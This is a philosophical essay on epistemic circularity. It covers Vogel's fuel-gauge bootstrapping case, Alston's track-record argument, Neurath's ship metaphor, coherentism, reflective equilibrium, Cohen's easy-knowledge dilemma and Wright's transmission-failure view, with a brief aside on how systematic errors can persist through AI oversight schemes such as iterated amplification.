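# Epistemic circularity: can a source of belief be used to check and improve itself?

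## What epistemic circularity is and what would make it constructive

Epistemic circularity occurs when someone defends a source of belief with premises that come from that source. A source is anything that produces beliefs or answers, such as the eyes, a thermometer, a witness, a rule of inference or a computer model. The defence usually aims to show that the source is reliable, meaning that it gives mostly true answers in the conditions in which people use it. Philosophers have argued about such defences since antiquity, because it is hard to see how else anyone could defend sight, memory or reasoning.

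The standard example is a car's fuel gauge. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel introduced it in 2000, and Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, spreads the story over ten days. Roxanne drives a car whose gauge is in fact reliable, but she has no reason to think so. She has no other way of telling how much fuel there is, since she can't see into the tank and can't remember whether she filled it recently. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, sets out her reasoning roughly like this:

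1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full. (She simply trusts the gauge.)
3. So on this occasion the reading matches the contents of the tank.
4. After ten days: I have read the gauge many times, and it matched every time.
5. So the reading always matches the contents of the tank.
6. So the gauge is reliable.

On some days the gauge reads a quarter or a half, and step 3 is the same. Most of the steps are simple deductions, and step 5 is ordinary induction. Yet hardly anyone thinks that Roxanne has learned anything about her gauge. Each day she had one piece of information about the fuel, the position of the needle, and she recorded it both as the gauge's reading and as the fuel level. A broken gauge stuck at "full" would have produced the same perfect record. Vogel called this procedure bootstrapping, which means inferring that a source is reliable from a record of successes established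 by the source itself. Philosophers agree much less about which step is at fault.

### The track-record argument

Roxanne could check her gauge with a dipstick. In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) worried about sources that have no such independent check, and his main case was sense perception. Suppose a woman looks out of the kitchen window and believes there is a goldfinch outside, and her husband wants to know whether she is right. If he looks for himself, he relies on his own eyes, and if he sets up a camera, someone has to look at the photographs. Alston also imagines a science of ecology so good that it could calculate where the goldfinch is, as astronomers calculated Neptune's position before they had seen it. That science would still need observations, both to establish its laws and to apply them to this case.

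The most direct defence of the senses starts with a large sample of beliefs that people formed by perception. For each belief, the defender reports what the person believed and whether it was true. If, say, 97% of the beliefs turn out to be true, the defender concludes that sense experience is a reliable source of belief. Alston asks what, if anything, is wrong with this argument.

The track-record argument is circular because of how the arguer came by its premises. They are about trees and goldfinches, and none of them states that the senses are reliable. This differs from what Alston calls logical circularity, where the conclusion is itself a premise, as in "p, therefore p", which is valid but useless. But if someone kept asking why the track-record premises deserve belief, the arguer would eventually have to answer that the senses are reliable. He assumes this in practice by trusting his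 eyes, even if he has never put it into words or thought of it. Anyone who seriously doubted the conclusion would also doubt the premises, so the argument could never persuade them.

*Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* (Lynch and Silva 2016) defines an argument as epistemically circular for a given person when its conclusion is that some source is reliable, the person believes at least one premise as a result of using that source, and the belief would otherwise have had no justification. The same argument can therefore be circular for one person and not for another. Suppose a notebook has ten entries, each recording what the gauge read and that the tank held the same amount. The entries make a circular argument for the gauge's reliability if Roxanne wrote them by looking only at the gauge, but a good argument if a mechanic wrote them after dipping the tank each time.

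A fuel gauge can therefore have a non-circular defence. Alston calls a source basic if any otherwise sound argument for its reliability will use premises drawn from the source itself. He thinks it plausible that perception, memory, introspection, and deductive and inductive reasoning are all basic. He supports this with examples of failed attempts to avoid the circularity. One argument for the reliability of the senses is that people who rely on them make successful predictions and that different observers agree with one another. But people find out about the success by looking and about the agreement by listening. Another argument is that without reliable senses people would have no common language in which to raise the question. But people learned by observing human beings that they could get a common language in no other way.

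Alston doesn't claim that this survey of arguments proves the general claim. He leaves open that an argument from pure reason, of the kind Descartes attempted, might vindicate the senses. Such an argument would have to rely on reason, and Descartes ran into the same circularity when he tried to defend reason. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, he tried to show that clear and distinct perceptions are true from premises that he accepted because he perceived them clearly and distinctly, and critics soon objected.

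### Crystal balls and the regress of reasons

Alston concluded in 1986 that a circular argument can still justify its conclusion. His reasoning depends on the view that a person who seems to see a tree, and has no reason to distrust the experience, is thereby justified in believing there is a tree. She doesn't first need a justified belief that her senses are reliable. If this view is right, the premises of the track-record argument are justified before anyone draws the conclusion, so they can justify it. The argument won't persuade someone who distrusts his senses, but it can lead a person who has only trusted them in practice to an explicit, reasoned belief that they are reliable.

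Some philosophers reject the view of perception on which this rests, but Alston himself raised a more damaging objection. In a 1993 book quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he observed that the same defence is open to crystal-ball gazing. If the ball is reliable, the gazer can consult it about its past pronouncements, find that they were true, and conclude that it is reliable. This establishes only that if a source is reliable, its record can show it to be. Someone who asks whether a source is reliable wants to distinguish trustworthy sources from the rest, and a test that every source can pass by its own judgment can't do that. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid compared the procedure to asking a man whether he is honest, since he will say yes whether he is or not.

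The encyclopedia reconciles Alston's two claims by distinguishing two senses of "showing" something. In the first sense, it means having a good argument with justified premises, and a person with working eyes may well have such an argument for their reliability. In the second, it means having an argument that a doubter could accept, which she does not have. This is a fair reading of Alston, but it doesn't resolve the problem in Roxanne's case. Nobody in her story doubts the gauge. She just doesn't know whether it is reliable, and her ten days of note-taking still look worthless.

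An old puzzle, the problem of the criterion, lies behind all this. To know which beliefs are true, one must first have a reliable way of telling true beliefs from false ones, but to know that a way of telling is reliable, one must first know which beliefs are true. The puzzle goes back to the Pyrrhonian sceptics. The best surviving account of their thought is a work by Sextus Empiricus, who probably lived in the second or third century CE, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick M. Chisholm* gives "the wheel" as the puzzle's other traditional name.

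A person who demands a reason for every reason can stop somewhere, go on for ever, or return to a reason already used. Alston dismisses the endless chain because nobody can carry out a demonstration with infinitely many steps, and because human beings have so few kinds of source that the chain would soon return to one of them. That leaves stopping or going in a circle, and he argues that everyone has to stop. Suppose that seeing a tree isn't enough to justify believing in it, and that one also needs a justified belief that seeing is reliable. Seeing plus that belief is now a new basis for believing in the tree, so by the same logic one needs a justified belief that this new basis is reliable, and so on. Alston asks why, if one may stop at some point, one may not stop at the outset.

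The drawback is that no belief can ever have what Alston calls full reflective justification, in which the believer has argued for every premise, and for every premise of those arguments, until no question remains. He calls this "a pipe dream", but he thinks its absence matters less than it seems to, since it doesn't limit what people can know or justifiably believe. People can examine any single belief while holding others fixed, but they can't examine all their beliefs at once.

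### Reliability, independence and two kinds of error

Whether a source of belief can usefully check and improve itself depends on what kind of error it makes.

For Alston, a source is reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs in the kinds of situation in which it normally operates. A good track record is only evidence of that tendency. If a fuel gauge is stuck at "full", it is unreliable even if it has been right all week because Roxanne's brother kept filling the tank. A gauge that reads correctly on ordinary roads is reliable even if it would go wrong with the car on its side.

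An independent check is a test whose errors are not tied to the errors of the source. Titelbaum complains, with some justice, that people who fault Roxanne for skipping independent checks say very little about what "independent" means. A second dial wired to the same float in the tank as the gauge can't check the float, because a leak in the float makes both dials wrong together. A dipstick can also mislead, if the light is bad or the stick is dirty, but it has no tendency to do so on the same days and in the same direction as the gauge. Even a dipstick that is less accurate than the gauge provides evidence about it, as long as their errors have separate causes.

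Random error varies from case to case and tends to cancel out: the needle trembles, now a little high, now a little low. Systematic error repeats: a bent float arm makes every reading a quarter of a tank too high. Suppose the car stands overnight in a locked garage and Roxanne takes several readings. Write $t$ for the true level, $b$ for the constant offset and $e_i$ for the tremble at the $i$-th reading. Then each reading is

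$$r_i = t + b + e_i .$$

If she averages $n$ readings, the trembles largely cancel (their contribution shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ if they are independent of one another and centred on zero), and the average approaches $t + b$, which still includes the full offset. If she instead subtracts one reading from another, she gets $r_i - r_j = e_i - e_j$, which doesn't contain $b$. Comparing these readings with one another can therefore reveal a jumpy needle but not a constant offset, however many readings she takes.

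Even to conclude from the jumpy needle that the gauge is unreliable, Roxanne needs outside information. She has to know that the fuel level stayed the same overnight, and she didn't learn that from the gauge. Without that knowledge, she could just as well conclude that the fuel level was changing.

Barnett illustrates the same contrast with an island of knights, who answer every yes-or-no question correctly, knaves, who answer incorrectly, and fools, who answer at random. Suppose a visitor asks a stranger ten times whether he is a knight. A fool has only one chance in 512 of giving the same answer every time, so the visitor will almost certainly detect him, but a knight and a knave will both say yes all ten times. The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that random unreliability would be detectable in eyesight too, because it would produce masses of inconsistent beliefs and people would notice.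 The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that systematic unreliability may be the more relevant possibility, and in that case people would go on believing that their vision was reliable.

### What a loop could deliver

Someone who uses a source of belief to examine itself might hope to make it more accurate, find an error in it, or gain a reason to trust it. They can achieve any one of these without the others.

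Averaging the overnight readings makes Roxanne more accurate if tremble is a large part of the problem, even if she does it out of habit without knowing why it helps. But it gives her no reason to trust the result, because she doesn't know how large $b$ is. If she finds that two readings a minute apart differ by half a tank, she learns that something is wrong, but she doesn't learn which reading to believe, and the gauge still isn't repaired. Checking the gauge against the dipstick can give her a reason to trust it, but if the gauge was fine all along, the check doesn't change how accurate the readings are. Confidence can also rise on its own. If a gauge with a bent float arm gives ten closely matching readings, Roxanne may well become surer of the fuel level while still being wrong by a quarter of a tank.

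Becoming more accurate and having reason to think you have are the easiest to confuse, partly because an outsider who already knows the right answers sees both at once. A mechanic with a dipstick can see Roxanne's averages improve, but Roxanne herself can't.

Improvements also differ in where they come from. The dipstick gives Roxanne new evidence. She could also reread her notebook and notice that the gauge read a quarter one evening and full the next morning, with no stop at a pump in between. That would be a real gain, made without any outside signal, because she would be making better use of readings she already had. But the gain is limited, since no arithmetic on the overnight readings will recover $b$. Her original list of matches provided neither kind of improvement, because it added no observation about the tank beyond the needle's position and drew nothing from the readings that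 could have distinguished a good gauge from a bad one.

A circular procedure is constructive if it leaves its user more accurate or better justified, and if it could have come out the other way. The second condition follows an old idea that Titelbaum revives: an investigation can support a claim only if it could also have undermined it. Roxanne's first procedure fails this condition because she knows before her first reading that she will record a match. The overnight test meets it because the needle might have jumped about. If the needle holds steady, she has ruled out one kind of fault and has slightly more reason to trust the gauge, though it could still be off by a constant amount.

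Two ways of training and supervising AI systems raise Roxanne's question. In iterated amplification, developers train a model to imitate an overseer helped by copies of the current model, then repeat the process with the new model as the helper. In weak-to-strong oversight, developers train or judge a stronger model using labels or verdicts from a weaker one. In both, the standard for each new model comes from an earlier or weaker one, so a constant error can pass from one to the next without producing any disagreement that would expose it.

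## Neurath's boat and the idea of repair from within

Alston thought that people can examine any one of their beliefs while holding others fixed, but can't examine all of them at once. Otto Neurath (1882–1945), a Viennese social scientist and philosopher, had already made much the same point by comparing people who improve their knowledge to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea. If he was right, Roxanne did nothing unusual in relying on some beliefs to examine others, because nobody can examine beliefs any other way. This leaves open whether such repairs improve people's beliefs or only keep them usable.

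Neurath was arguing against Descartes. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes compared reforming his opinions to pulling down a house and rebuilding it. Karl Popper, in *On Sources of Knowledge and Ignorance*, describes this as a demand to give up every belief whose truth one hasn't seen for oneself. Descartes realised that a man needs somewhere to live while his house is rebuilt, so he adopted a few provisional rules of conduct for the meantime. Neurath replied in a 1913 essay that thinking needs provisional rules too, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Otto Neurath* (2010) explains. Someone who has put aside every belief has none left to rely on in the meantime, or to use in working out new ones.

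### The ship in its versions

The ship first appeared in an article on war economics, also in 1913, in a passage that Zovko and Renić (2024) translate in *Neurath's Ship Metaphor*. The sailors can't put into harbour, so they replace plank after plank with ones they carry on board. This changes the shape of the whole, and the new ship can only come from constantly reshaping the old one. Neurath was writing about economics, which he considered especially tied to its own past.

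He used the ship again in 1921 against Oswald Spengler, whose bestselling book predicted the downfall of Western civilisation by analogy with Greece and Rome. Neurath wrote in *Anti-Spengler* (English translation 1973) that people have to go forward without certainty, and that the only question is whether they realise it. In this version, when the sailors take away a beam, they must put a new one in its place at once, while the rest of the ship supports the work. They can give the ship an entirely new shape with old beams and driftwood, but only gradually.

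Neurath took his reason from the physicist Pierre Duhem, who had argued that every statement about an event depends on many hypotheses. Suppose Roxanne's fuel gauge reads half when she expected full. The gauge may be wrong, but she may also have misremembered her last visit to the pump, or someone may have siphoned the fuel. The reading conflicts with her beliefs as a group, and she can't tell from it alone which one to change.

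The most often quoted version comes from "Protocol Statements", a 1932 article. Protocol statements are records of observations. Some members of the Vienna Circle, the group of scientifically minded philosophers to which Neurath belonged, hoped that these records could give science a secure starting point. Neurath denied that such a starting point exists. In his image, the sailors can never take the ship apart in dry dock and rebuild it from the best components. He also warned that vague everyday terms always remain part of the ship, and that reducing vagueness in one place may increase it in another.

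Neurath's sample protocol shows why he wouldn't exempt observations from repair. At 3:17 Otto records that at 3:16 he said to himself that at 3:15 he had perceived a table in the room. Each layer of the report could be wrong. Otto may have hallucinated the table, put his experience into the wrong words, or made a mistake in the record. If a report like this conflicts with a theory, scientists may cancel the report and keep the theory. Commentators call this the Neurath Principle.

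In Neurath's image, the sailors can replace any plank, but not all of them at once. Someone who moves from "any of my beliefs might be false" to "I shall set them all aside" mistakes being able to replace each plank at some time for being able to replace them all together. The planks that carry the load during a repair don't have to be very good. They only have to hold until the new plank is in, and the sailors can replace them later.

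### Quine, Lorenzen and Zolo

The American philosopher W. V. Quine made the ship famous. He used Neurath's German sentence as a motto for *Word and Object* (1960) and returned to the picture for decades. He took it to mean that philosophers are aboard with the scientists and have no place outside science from which to certify it in advance. So he thought philosophers who study knowledge may use any findings from psychology, physiology or physics.

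This looks circular, because a philosopher who cites research on the eye to explain why people can trust their eyes is relying on researchers who used their own. Quine answered in "Epistemology Naturalized" (1969) that the circle should worry only someone who hopes to derive science from something more certain than science, and he had given up that hope. His naturalist accepts the whole inherited theory of the world for now, but also believes that some parts of it are wrong, without yet being able to say which.

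Quine's answer removes a reason for forbidding circular checks, but it doesn't show that they achieve anything. Sometimes they do. Anyone can find the blind spot in one eye by closing the other, staring at a fixed point and moving a small mark sideways until it vanishes. This test uses only the eye to find a fault in the eye. Unlike Roxanne's list of matches, it could also have turned out differently, since the mark might have stayed in view throughout.

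Paul Lorenzen, a German philosopher of mathematics, agreed that there is no land within reach but didn't think that people have to stay on board. Zovko and Renić quote a 1968 passage in which he compares natural language to a ship at sea. He reasoned that if there is no land, somebody must have built the first ship in the water. Those ancestors could swim, and they made a raft from the wood they had. They improved it until it became a comfortable boat, and its passengers no longer dare to jump in and start again. Lorenzen proposed that, to understand the method of our thinking, we should imagine ourselves without the boat, that is, without language, and work out what swimmers would have to do to build a raft.

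Lorenzen began from practical life, meaning things people can do before they have any theory about them, whereas Descartes began from certainties. For example, a child can lay two sticks side by side before she knows the word "longer", and a teacher can then use that action to introduce the word. If each step uses only what earlier steps have supplied, the reconstruction is not circular.

Danilo Zolo, an Italian philosopher who published a book on Neurath in 1989, read Neurath's ship as a metaphor for a circularity of language and concepts that nobody can escape, whether in science, ethics or politics. He concluded that it rules out any "constructive philosophy", by which he meant one that looks for a first step from which to build. He also rejected Quine's reading, which he thought reduced the ship to an argument for treating the study of knowledge as a natural science.

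Zolo's reading exposes a weakness in Lorenzen's plan. Whoever reconstructs the raft already has a full language and uses its standards to decide which steps are justified, so nobody really starts in the water. But the exercise can still show that a particular concept, such as length, doesn't depend on the circle for its meaning, which makes that part of the ship easier to inspect.

### Support that does not run in a line

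Neurath said that a statement is correct if people can fit it into the body of statements they have already brought into harmony. Later philosophers developed this idea into coherentism. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, modern coherentists usually offer a theory of what justifies beliefs, not of what makes them true.

In the encyclopedia's example, a detective investigating a robbery believes that John was at the scene, that he owns a gun of the type the robber used, and that he paid a large sum into his bank account the next day. If she defends the first belief with the second, the second with the third, and the third with the first, she is arguing in a circle, because she ends up appealing to the belief she was asked to defend.

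The American philosopher Laurence BonJour replied in 1985 that this objection wrongly assumes that each belief receives its justification from the one before. On his view, justification belongs primarily to a whole system of beliefs, which has it if the beliefs fit together well enough. A single belief is justified only through its place in the system. The detective therefore has to ask how well her beliefs support one another, rather than find a first belief or reason in a circle. C. I. Lewis had proposed a test for that support: each statement should become more probable if all the others are assumed true. John's gun and his sudden wealth make it more likely that he was at the scene, and his presence there with such a gun makes the deposit less surprising.

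Critics answer that this is still circular. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* gives their argument: a system coheres only because its beliefs support one another, so each belief helps to support itself. Some coherentists have replied that a large enough circle does no harm, but people can construct a large circle for any claim, just as they can a small one. A better reply compares beliefs to the bricks of an arch, which hold one another up. Critics who merely deny that beliefs can support one another in this way beg the question.

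This is a good answer to the charge that mutual support is worthless in principle, but it would also justify Roxanne's beliefs. She believes that the gauge read "full", that the tank was full and that the gauge is reliable. These beliefs fit together perfectly, and each makes the others more probable, as Lewis requires. The detective's case is stronger only if her beliefs come from different sources, such as a witness, a gun register and a bank, because these could have contradicted one another. Every entry in Roxanne's notebook comes from the same gauge. The arch is also a poor analogy for support that comes only from within, since its bricks hold one another up only as long as the ground supports both ends.

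### Adjusting rules and judgements to each other

People can repair their methods of reasoning in the same way as their beliefs. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman asked what could justify a rule of inference. He answered that people test rules and the particular inferences they accept against each other. They change a rule if it leads to a conclusion they are unwilling to accept, and drop an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. Goodman admitted that this is circular, but he considered the circle virtuous.

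Suppose a man has learned from coins and dice that past results don't affect the odds of the next one. He then watches a dealer turn over cards from a shuffled pack of 52, and the first five are red. His rule gives black an even chance on the next card. But he judges that black is now more likely, since 26 of the remaining 47 cards (about 55%) are black. He trusts his count more than his rule, so he amends the rule: past results don't affect the odds *unless they remove something from the pool*. The new rule still gives the answers he accepts for coins and dice.

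Later he plays roulette, and after five reds in a row he feels that black is due. A spin removes nothing from the wheel, so this judgement conflicts with his amended rule. He now trusts the rule more, so he gives up the judgement. In the first conflict he corrected the rule, but this time he corrects the judgement.

Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett pointed out in 1980 that the procedure might also lead someone to accept bad reasoning. Another gambler could trust his feeling more, adopt the rule that luck evens out, and make his rules and judgements fully agree. A long tally of spins could settle the matter by showing how often black follows five reds. But the tally would have to record what the wheel did, which neither gambler can determine by adjusting his opinions.

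According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most epistemologists reject coherentism. It has won wide acceptance only in moral philosophy, largely because of John Rawls's related idea of reflective equilibrium.

### Coherent systems and the world

The roulette players face the two standard objections to coherentism. The isolation objection is that coherence is a relation among beliefs, so a system could be coherent and have nothing to do with the world. Bertrand Russell made this objection to Neurath in *An Inquiry into Meaning and Truth* (1940), where he said that when he orders dinner in a restaurant, he wants food to arrive, not for his words to fit in with other words. The other objection is that any coherent system could have an equally coherent rival that contradicts it, so if coherence alone justified beliefs, it would justify believing either system. A carefully plotted novel,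 for example, may be more coherent than an honest history.

Most coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to experience. BonJour gives this role to "cognitively spontaneous" beliefs, which come to people without their having inferred them. For example, someone opens the curtains and finds herself believing that it is raining, whether or not she wants it to be. Observation therefore adds beliefs that the believer didn't choose, and a system of beliefs that has drifted away from the world should increasingly conflict with them. A novel avoids this conflict only because nobody tests it against observation.

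That is a serious answer, but it concedes more of pure coherentism than it seems to. If spontaneous beliefs deserve a little trust before anyone compares them with other beliefs, then coherence only adds to justification they already had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes such views as weak foundationalism. If they deserve no trust on their own, it isn't obvious why their agreement should provide any justification. Mathematical theorems about probability have since addressed this question.

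The Neurath Principle allows scientists to cancel observation reports, which creates a further difficulty. Scientists need this freedom because instruments break and witnesses make mistakes. But a group that cancelled every report it disliked could keep its system coherent whatever happened, so the system's survival would be no evidence for it. Observation can test a system only if people sometimes keep a report they would rather cancel.

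Moritz Schlick, the leader of the Vienna Circle, wanted a firmer foundation than reports that anyone could later reject. He appealed to momentary experiences such as "blue here now", which he thought a person can't be wrong about while having them. But he conceded that these experiences aren't part of science and that nobody can derive scientific statements from them. Once someone writes one down for later use, it becomes an ordinary record that may contain a mistake, so scientists, like Neurath's sailors, still have no secure foundation to rebuild from.

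Neurath responded to the problem of rival systems by appealing to history. Scientists start from the theories, records and working habits that their predecessors left them, and in practice these rule out most of the other coherent systems that someone might invent. This explains why scientists don't drift from one invented system to another, but it doesn't show that the system they inherited is right.

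In 1937 Neurath wrote that discussion can only establish how many scientists and other people accept a statement, and that nobody can compare new ideas with an unalterable standard of truth. Zovko and Renić similarly object that, on this view, a scientific community counts as right whenever its members agree. This is the isolation objection applied to a community's beliefs instead of a single person's.

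### Repair, improvement and the dock

Neurath's 1921 rule that sailors must replace a beam as soon as they remove it keeps the ship afloat, but it doesn't make the new beam better than the old one. A watertight ship can still be hundreds of miles off course. If the crew's measuring rod is too short, they can't discover this by comparing planks measured with it, just as Roxanne couldn't detect a bent float arm by comparing her fuel gauge's readings with each other. Neurath's 1932 warning is even less encouraging, since vagueness that the crew removes from one part of the ship may reappear in another.

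Neurath's last version, published in 1944, comes closer to an account of improvement. The sailors start with a clumsy, rather round vessel and reshape it to be more like a fish. Presumably a fishlike hull is better because it moves through the water more easily, and the crew could judge this by how the ship sails rather than by how well its planks fit together.

The versions also differ in where the timber comes from. In 1913 the sailors use planks already on board, whereas in 1921 and 1944 they also collect driftwood. A crew with only its own stores can still throw out rotten planks and move sound ones to where they matter most, much as Roxanne could reread her notebook and find a contradiction. But it can't end up with better timber than it had at the start. Hasok Chang's account of how scientists improved thermometers fills in much of what the boat image leaves out.

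Zovko and Renić also complain that the picture is bad seamanship. In their view, pulling a plank out of the hull at sea would sink the ship, and every sailor knows that such work belongs in a dock. They find it absurd that two empiricists chose a picture so far from experience. That overstates the case, because crews do make repairs at sea. When James Cook's *Endeavour* struck the Great Barrier Reef in 1770, his men slowed the leak by drawing a sail packed with wool and oakum under the hull. But this only kept the ship afloat. To mend the hull properly, they had to beach it at a river mouth, where they stayed for about seven weeks.

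Neurath would have answered that knowledge as a whole cannot be checked from outside, and Alston would have agreed about perception or reasoning as a whole. Most single instruments and methods, however, can be checked independently. For example, a mechanic can take Roxanne's gauge out of the car and test it with a measured quantity of fuel.

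## What the thought experiments about self-checking sources show

Jonathan Vogel deliberately gave Roxanne no independent check on her fuel gauge, such as a mechanic. Real drivers check their gauges without meaning to, because they see the needle fall as they drive and rise when they fill the tank. Bondy notes in *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure* that a person without any such check would have to be very odd. Perhaps Roxanne never drives the car but turns it on every day to look at the fuel level. Vogel needed an odd case because he wanted one in which a leading theory of knowledge implies that someone has learned something, although almost anyone can see that she hasn't.

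Thought experiments serve as evidence much as Goodman's particular inferences do. A philosopher works out what a theory implies about an imagined person and compares it with people's intuitions about her. If the two conflict, the philosopher must reject either the theory or the intuition. So it matters how firm the intuition is and which theories really have the unwelcome implication.

### The case against reliabilism

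Vogel was arguing against reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer knows nothing about the process. Altschul (2012), in *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, illustrates the appeal of this view with a young child who sees a red cube and knows that it is there. She can't give a reason for trusting her eyes, and she may be too young to wonder whether her experience is accurate. If knowledge required such reflection, she wouldn't know about the cube. Reliabilists can say that she knows because her vision is reliable.

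Richard Fumerton objected in 1995 that if reliability is enough to justify a belief, people with reliable eyes can use them to justify the belief that their eyes are reliable. "You cannot use perception to justify the reliability of perception!" he wrote (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy), and he said the same of memory and induction. He called the circularity "pathetic" and hoped his readers would agree, which he thought would give them a powerful reason to reject externalism in general, the family of theories on which what justifies a belief may lie outside the believer's awareness.

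Vogel gave a more precise argument in 2000. He stipulated that Roxanne's gauge is highly reliable. She has good eyesight, so she reads the needle reliably, and she forms her beliefs about the tank by trusting the gauge. From these beliefs she deduces that the gauge is right each time, then infers by induction that it is reliable. Reliabilists accept both kinds of inference. Every belief along the way comes from a reliable process, so reliabilism implies that she ends up knowing her gauge is reliable. Vogel thought she obviously doesn't know this, and concluded that reliabilism is false.

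Roxanne's case is better evidence than Fumerton's exclamation because hardly anyone disputes the verdict on it. Fumerton's intuition was already in dispute when he appealed to it, since Alston had argued that people can gain a justified belief that their senses are reliable in the way Fumerton found absurd. But Roxanne's case concerns a gauge, which she could do without. It counts against using eyesight to show that eyesight is reliable only if trusting one's own eyes is the same sort of thing as trusting a gauge, and some philosophers deny that it is.

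### Cohen's dilemma

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that reliabilists aren't the only ones in trouble. He stated a principle that he called KR: a source can give a person knowledge only if she knows that the source is reliable. Anyone who rejects KR accepts what Cohen called basic knowledge, which a person gets from a source before she knows that the source is reliable. (This is a different use of "basic" from Alston's.)

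Many evidentialists reject KR. They hold that evidence justifies beliefs, and that seeming to see a tree is by itself enough evidence to believe there is one. So they have no obvious reason to reject the track-record argument for the senses.

The natural response is to accept KR and insist that knowledge of reliability comes first. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows where this leads by setting out the old problem of the criterion as two assumptions:

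1. A person can know something through a source only if she first knows that the source is reliable.
2. She can know that the source is reliable only if she first knows that some of the beliefs it gives her are true.

The first assumption requires Roxanne to know that her gauge is reliable before she can learn anything from it. The second requires her to know already that some of its readings were true. She could check those readings with a dipstick, but the first assumption also applies to the dipstick and to the eyes she reads it with. She will need a third source to check the second, and Alston noted that such a chain soon returns to a source already used. She then has to know each of two things before the other, so she can know neither.

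Philosophers who deny basic knowledge have to explain how anybody knows anything, and those who allow it have to explain what is wrong with Roxanne's notebook. James Van Cleve argued in 2003 that the only alternative to easy knowledge is scepticism, and he accepted easy knowledge. It seems obvious to Altschul that a man who uses his eyesight to vindicate itself has been irresponsible, because proper evidence would include something further, such as his optometrist's word. If avoiding scepticism means giving up intuitions this strong, Altschul doesn't see why scepticism would be any worse.

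Cohen's wording of KR seems to leave a way out, because it requires a person to know that her source is reliable but doesn't require her to know this first. Coherentists can use this, since they think knowledge can appear in a whole system of beliefs at once. On their view, Roxanne knows nothing about her fuel for nine days. On the tenth she adds the belief that the gauge is reliable, and her beliefs now support one another. She comes to know at the same moment that every reading was right and that the gauge is reliable, so she never breaks KR.

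Van Cleve replied that this changes only when Roxanne gains the knowledge. She has still looked at the same needle and written down the same entries, so if that was too little work to give her the knowledge before, it still is.

Ernest Sosa proposed in 1997 that there are two grades of knowledge. Animal knowledge is true belief from a reliable source, and the child has it about the cube. Reflective knowledge also requires a coherent view of one's own sources and their reliability, so it satisfies KR. Cohen and Van Cleve objected that this still makes knowledge too easy. Roxanne can acquire animal knowledge that her gauge is reliable just by filling in her notebook. Once she has it, she also has the coherent view that turns it into reflective knowledge, without having to reason any differently.

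Thomas Reid had tried to avoid the problem by denying the second assumption. He thought that people know without inference, through a faculty he called common sense, that their faculties are reliable. But then they also need to know that common sense is reliable, and they can know that only through common sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to deciding whether to trust a guru. It would be foolish to believe everything he says and then treat his record as evidence that he is reliable. Simply believing him when he says he is reliable would be even easier, but no better.

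### Doubters and the merely ignorant

In the years after Cohen's paper, Peter Markie and James Pryor suggested that circular arguments fail only in the way Alston had admitted, by being unable to persuade someone who doubts their conclusion. This view accounts for a real failure without implying that ordinary people lack knowledge. It may also explain why such arguments look worse than they are, since people often judge an argument by whether it would help a doubter.

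But Roxanne isn't trying to persuade anyone. In 2004 Michael Bergmann described a way circular reasoning can fail even when no one else is involved. Suppose a man comes to doubt his colour vision. His doubt undermines his justification for every belief he forms by looking at colours. He can't restore it by looking at a tomato and noting that it looks red and is red, because he is no longer justified in believing that it is red. So circular reasoning can't remove a doubt that someone already has. But Bergmann thinks that if a person has no such doubt, the same reasoning can justify her belief that her source is reliable.

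Roxanne is a hard case for this diagnosis too, since she is merely ignorant about her gauge and has no doubt to remove. In a reply to critics of his later work, Bergmann makes the condition stricter, saying that the reasoning can justify a belief when the person neither doubts the source nor ought to doubt it. He could then say that a driver like Roxanne, who knows nothing about her gauge, ought to question it, whereas a child has no such duty towards her eyes. That sounds right, but he still needs a reason why we ought to question gauges but not eyes, and the observation that circular arguments can't remove doubts doesn't give one.

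### Support that does not reach the conclusion

Usually, when someone draws a valid conclusion from a justified belief, the justification passes to the conclusion. If Smith's fingerprints on the weapon justify a detective in believing that he committed the murder, she can infer that Brown didn't, and she now has a reason to believe that too. Philosophers say that justification transmits from premise to conclusion.

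Crispin Wright thinks that circular arguments go wrong when the justification for their premises doesn't carry over to their conclusion. In *Replies Part IV*, he gives the example of asking Smith the time. Smith glances at his watch and says that it is eight o'clock. You infer that it is probably eight o'clock, and therefore that Smith told the truth. Nobody can learn in this way that Smith is truthful, because anyone who accepts that it is eight o'clock has already taken his word for it. Roxanne, the driver in Jonathan Vogel's thought experiment, makes the same kind of inference each morning when she believes her gas gauge and concludes that it read correctly.

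Wright separates transmission from a weaker principle called closure. In Fred Dretske's example, a zoo visitor sees a striped animal and believes it is a zebra. If it is a zebra, it isn't a mule disguised to look like one. Closure requires only that, if she is justified in believing it is a zebra, she has justification available from some source, such as her knowledge of zoos, for believing it isn't a disguised mule. Transmission would require that she could get this justification from seeing the animal, but she can't, because a well-disguised mule would look the same.

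Wright argued in 2004 that the track-record argument for the senses fails because nobody is justified in accepting its premises without already being justified in accepting its conclusion. But this requirement is a version of the first assumption in Cohen's dilemma, so Wright has to say where the earlier justification comes from. His answer is entitlement, a right to take certain things for granted without collecting evidence for them. He took the idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who compared such assumptions to the hinges that must stay put if a door is to turn. Wright thinks that someone who refused to take anything for granted would gain no rigour and would be unable to think.

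Wright can treat the gauge and the eyes differently, as he should, if people have entitlements only to what inquiry can't do without. Roxanne could still think without a fuel gauge, so she isn't entitled to trust one without evidence. But Duncan Pritchard objected that Wright has shown only that it is practical to assume the senses are reliable, which a sceptic can accept, and has given no reason to think the assumption is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also objects that once people are entitled to trust their senses, nothing in Wright's account seems to stop them from using the track-record argument to gain ordinary evidence that their senses are reliable, in addition to the entitlement.

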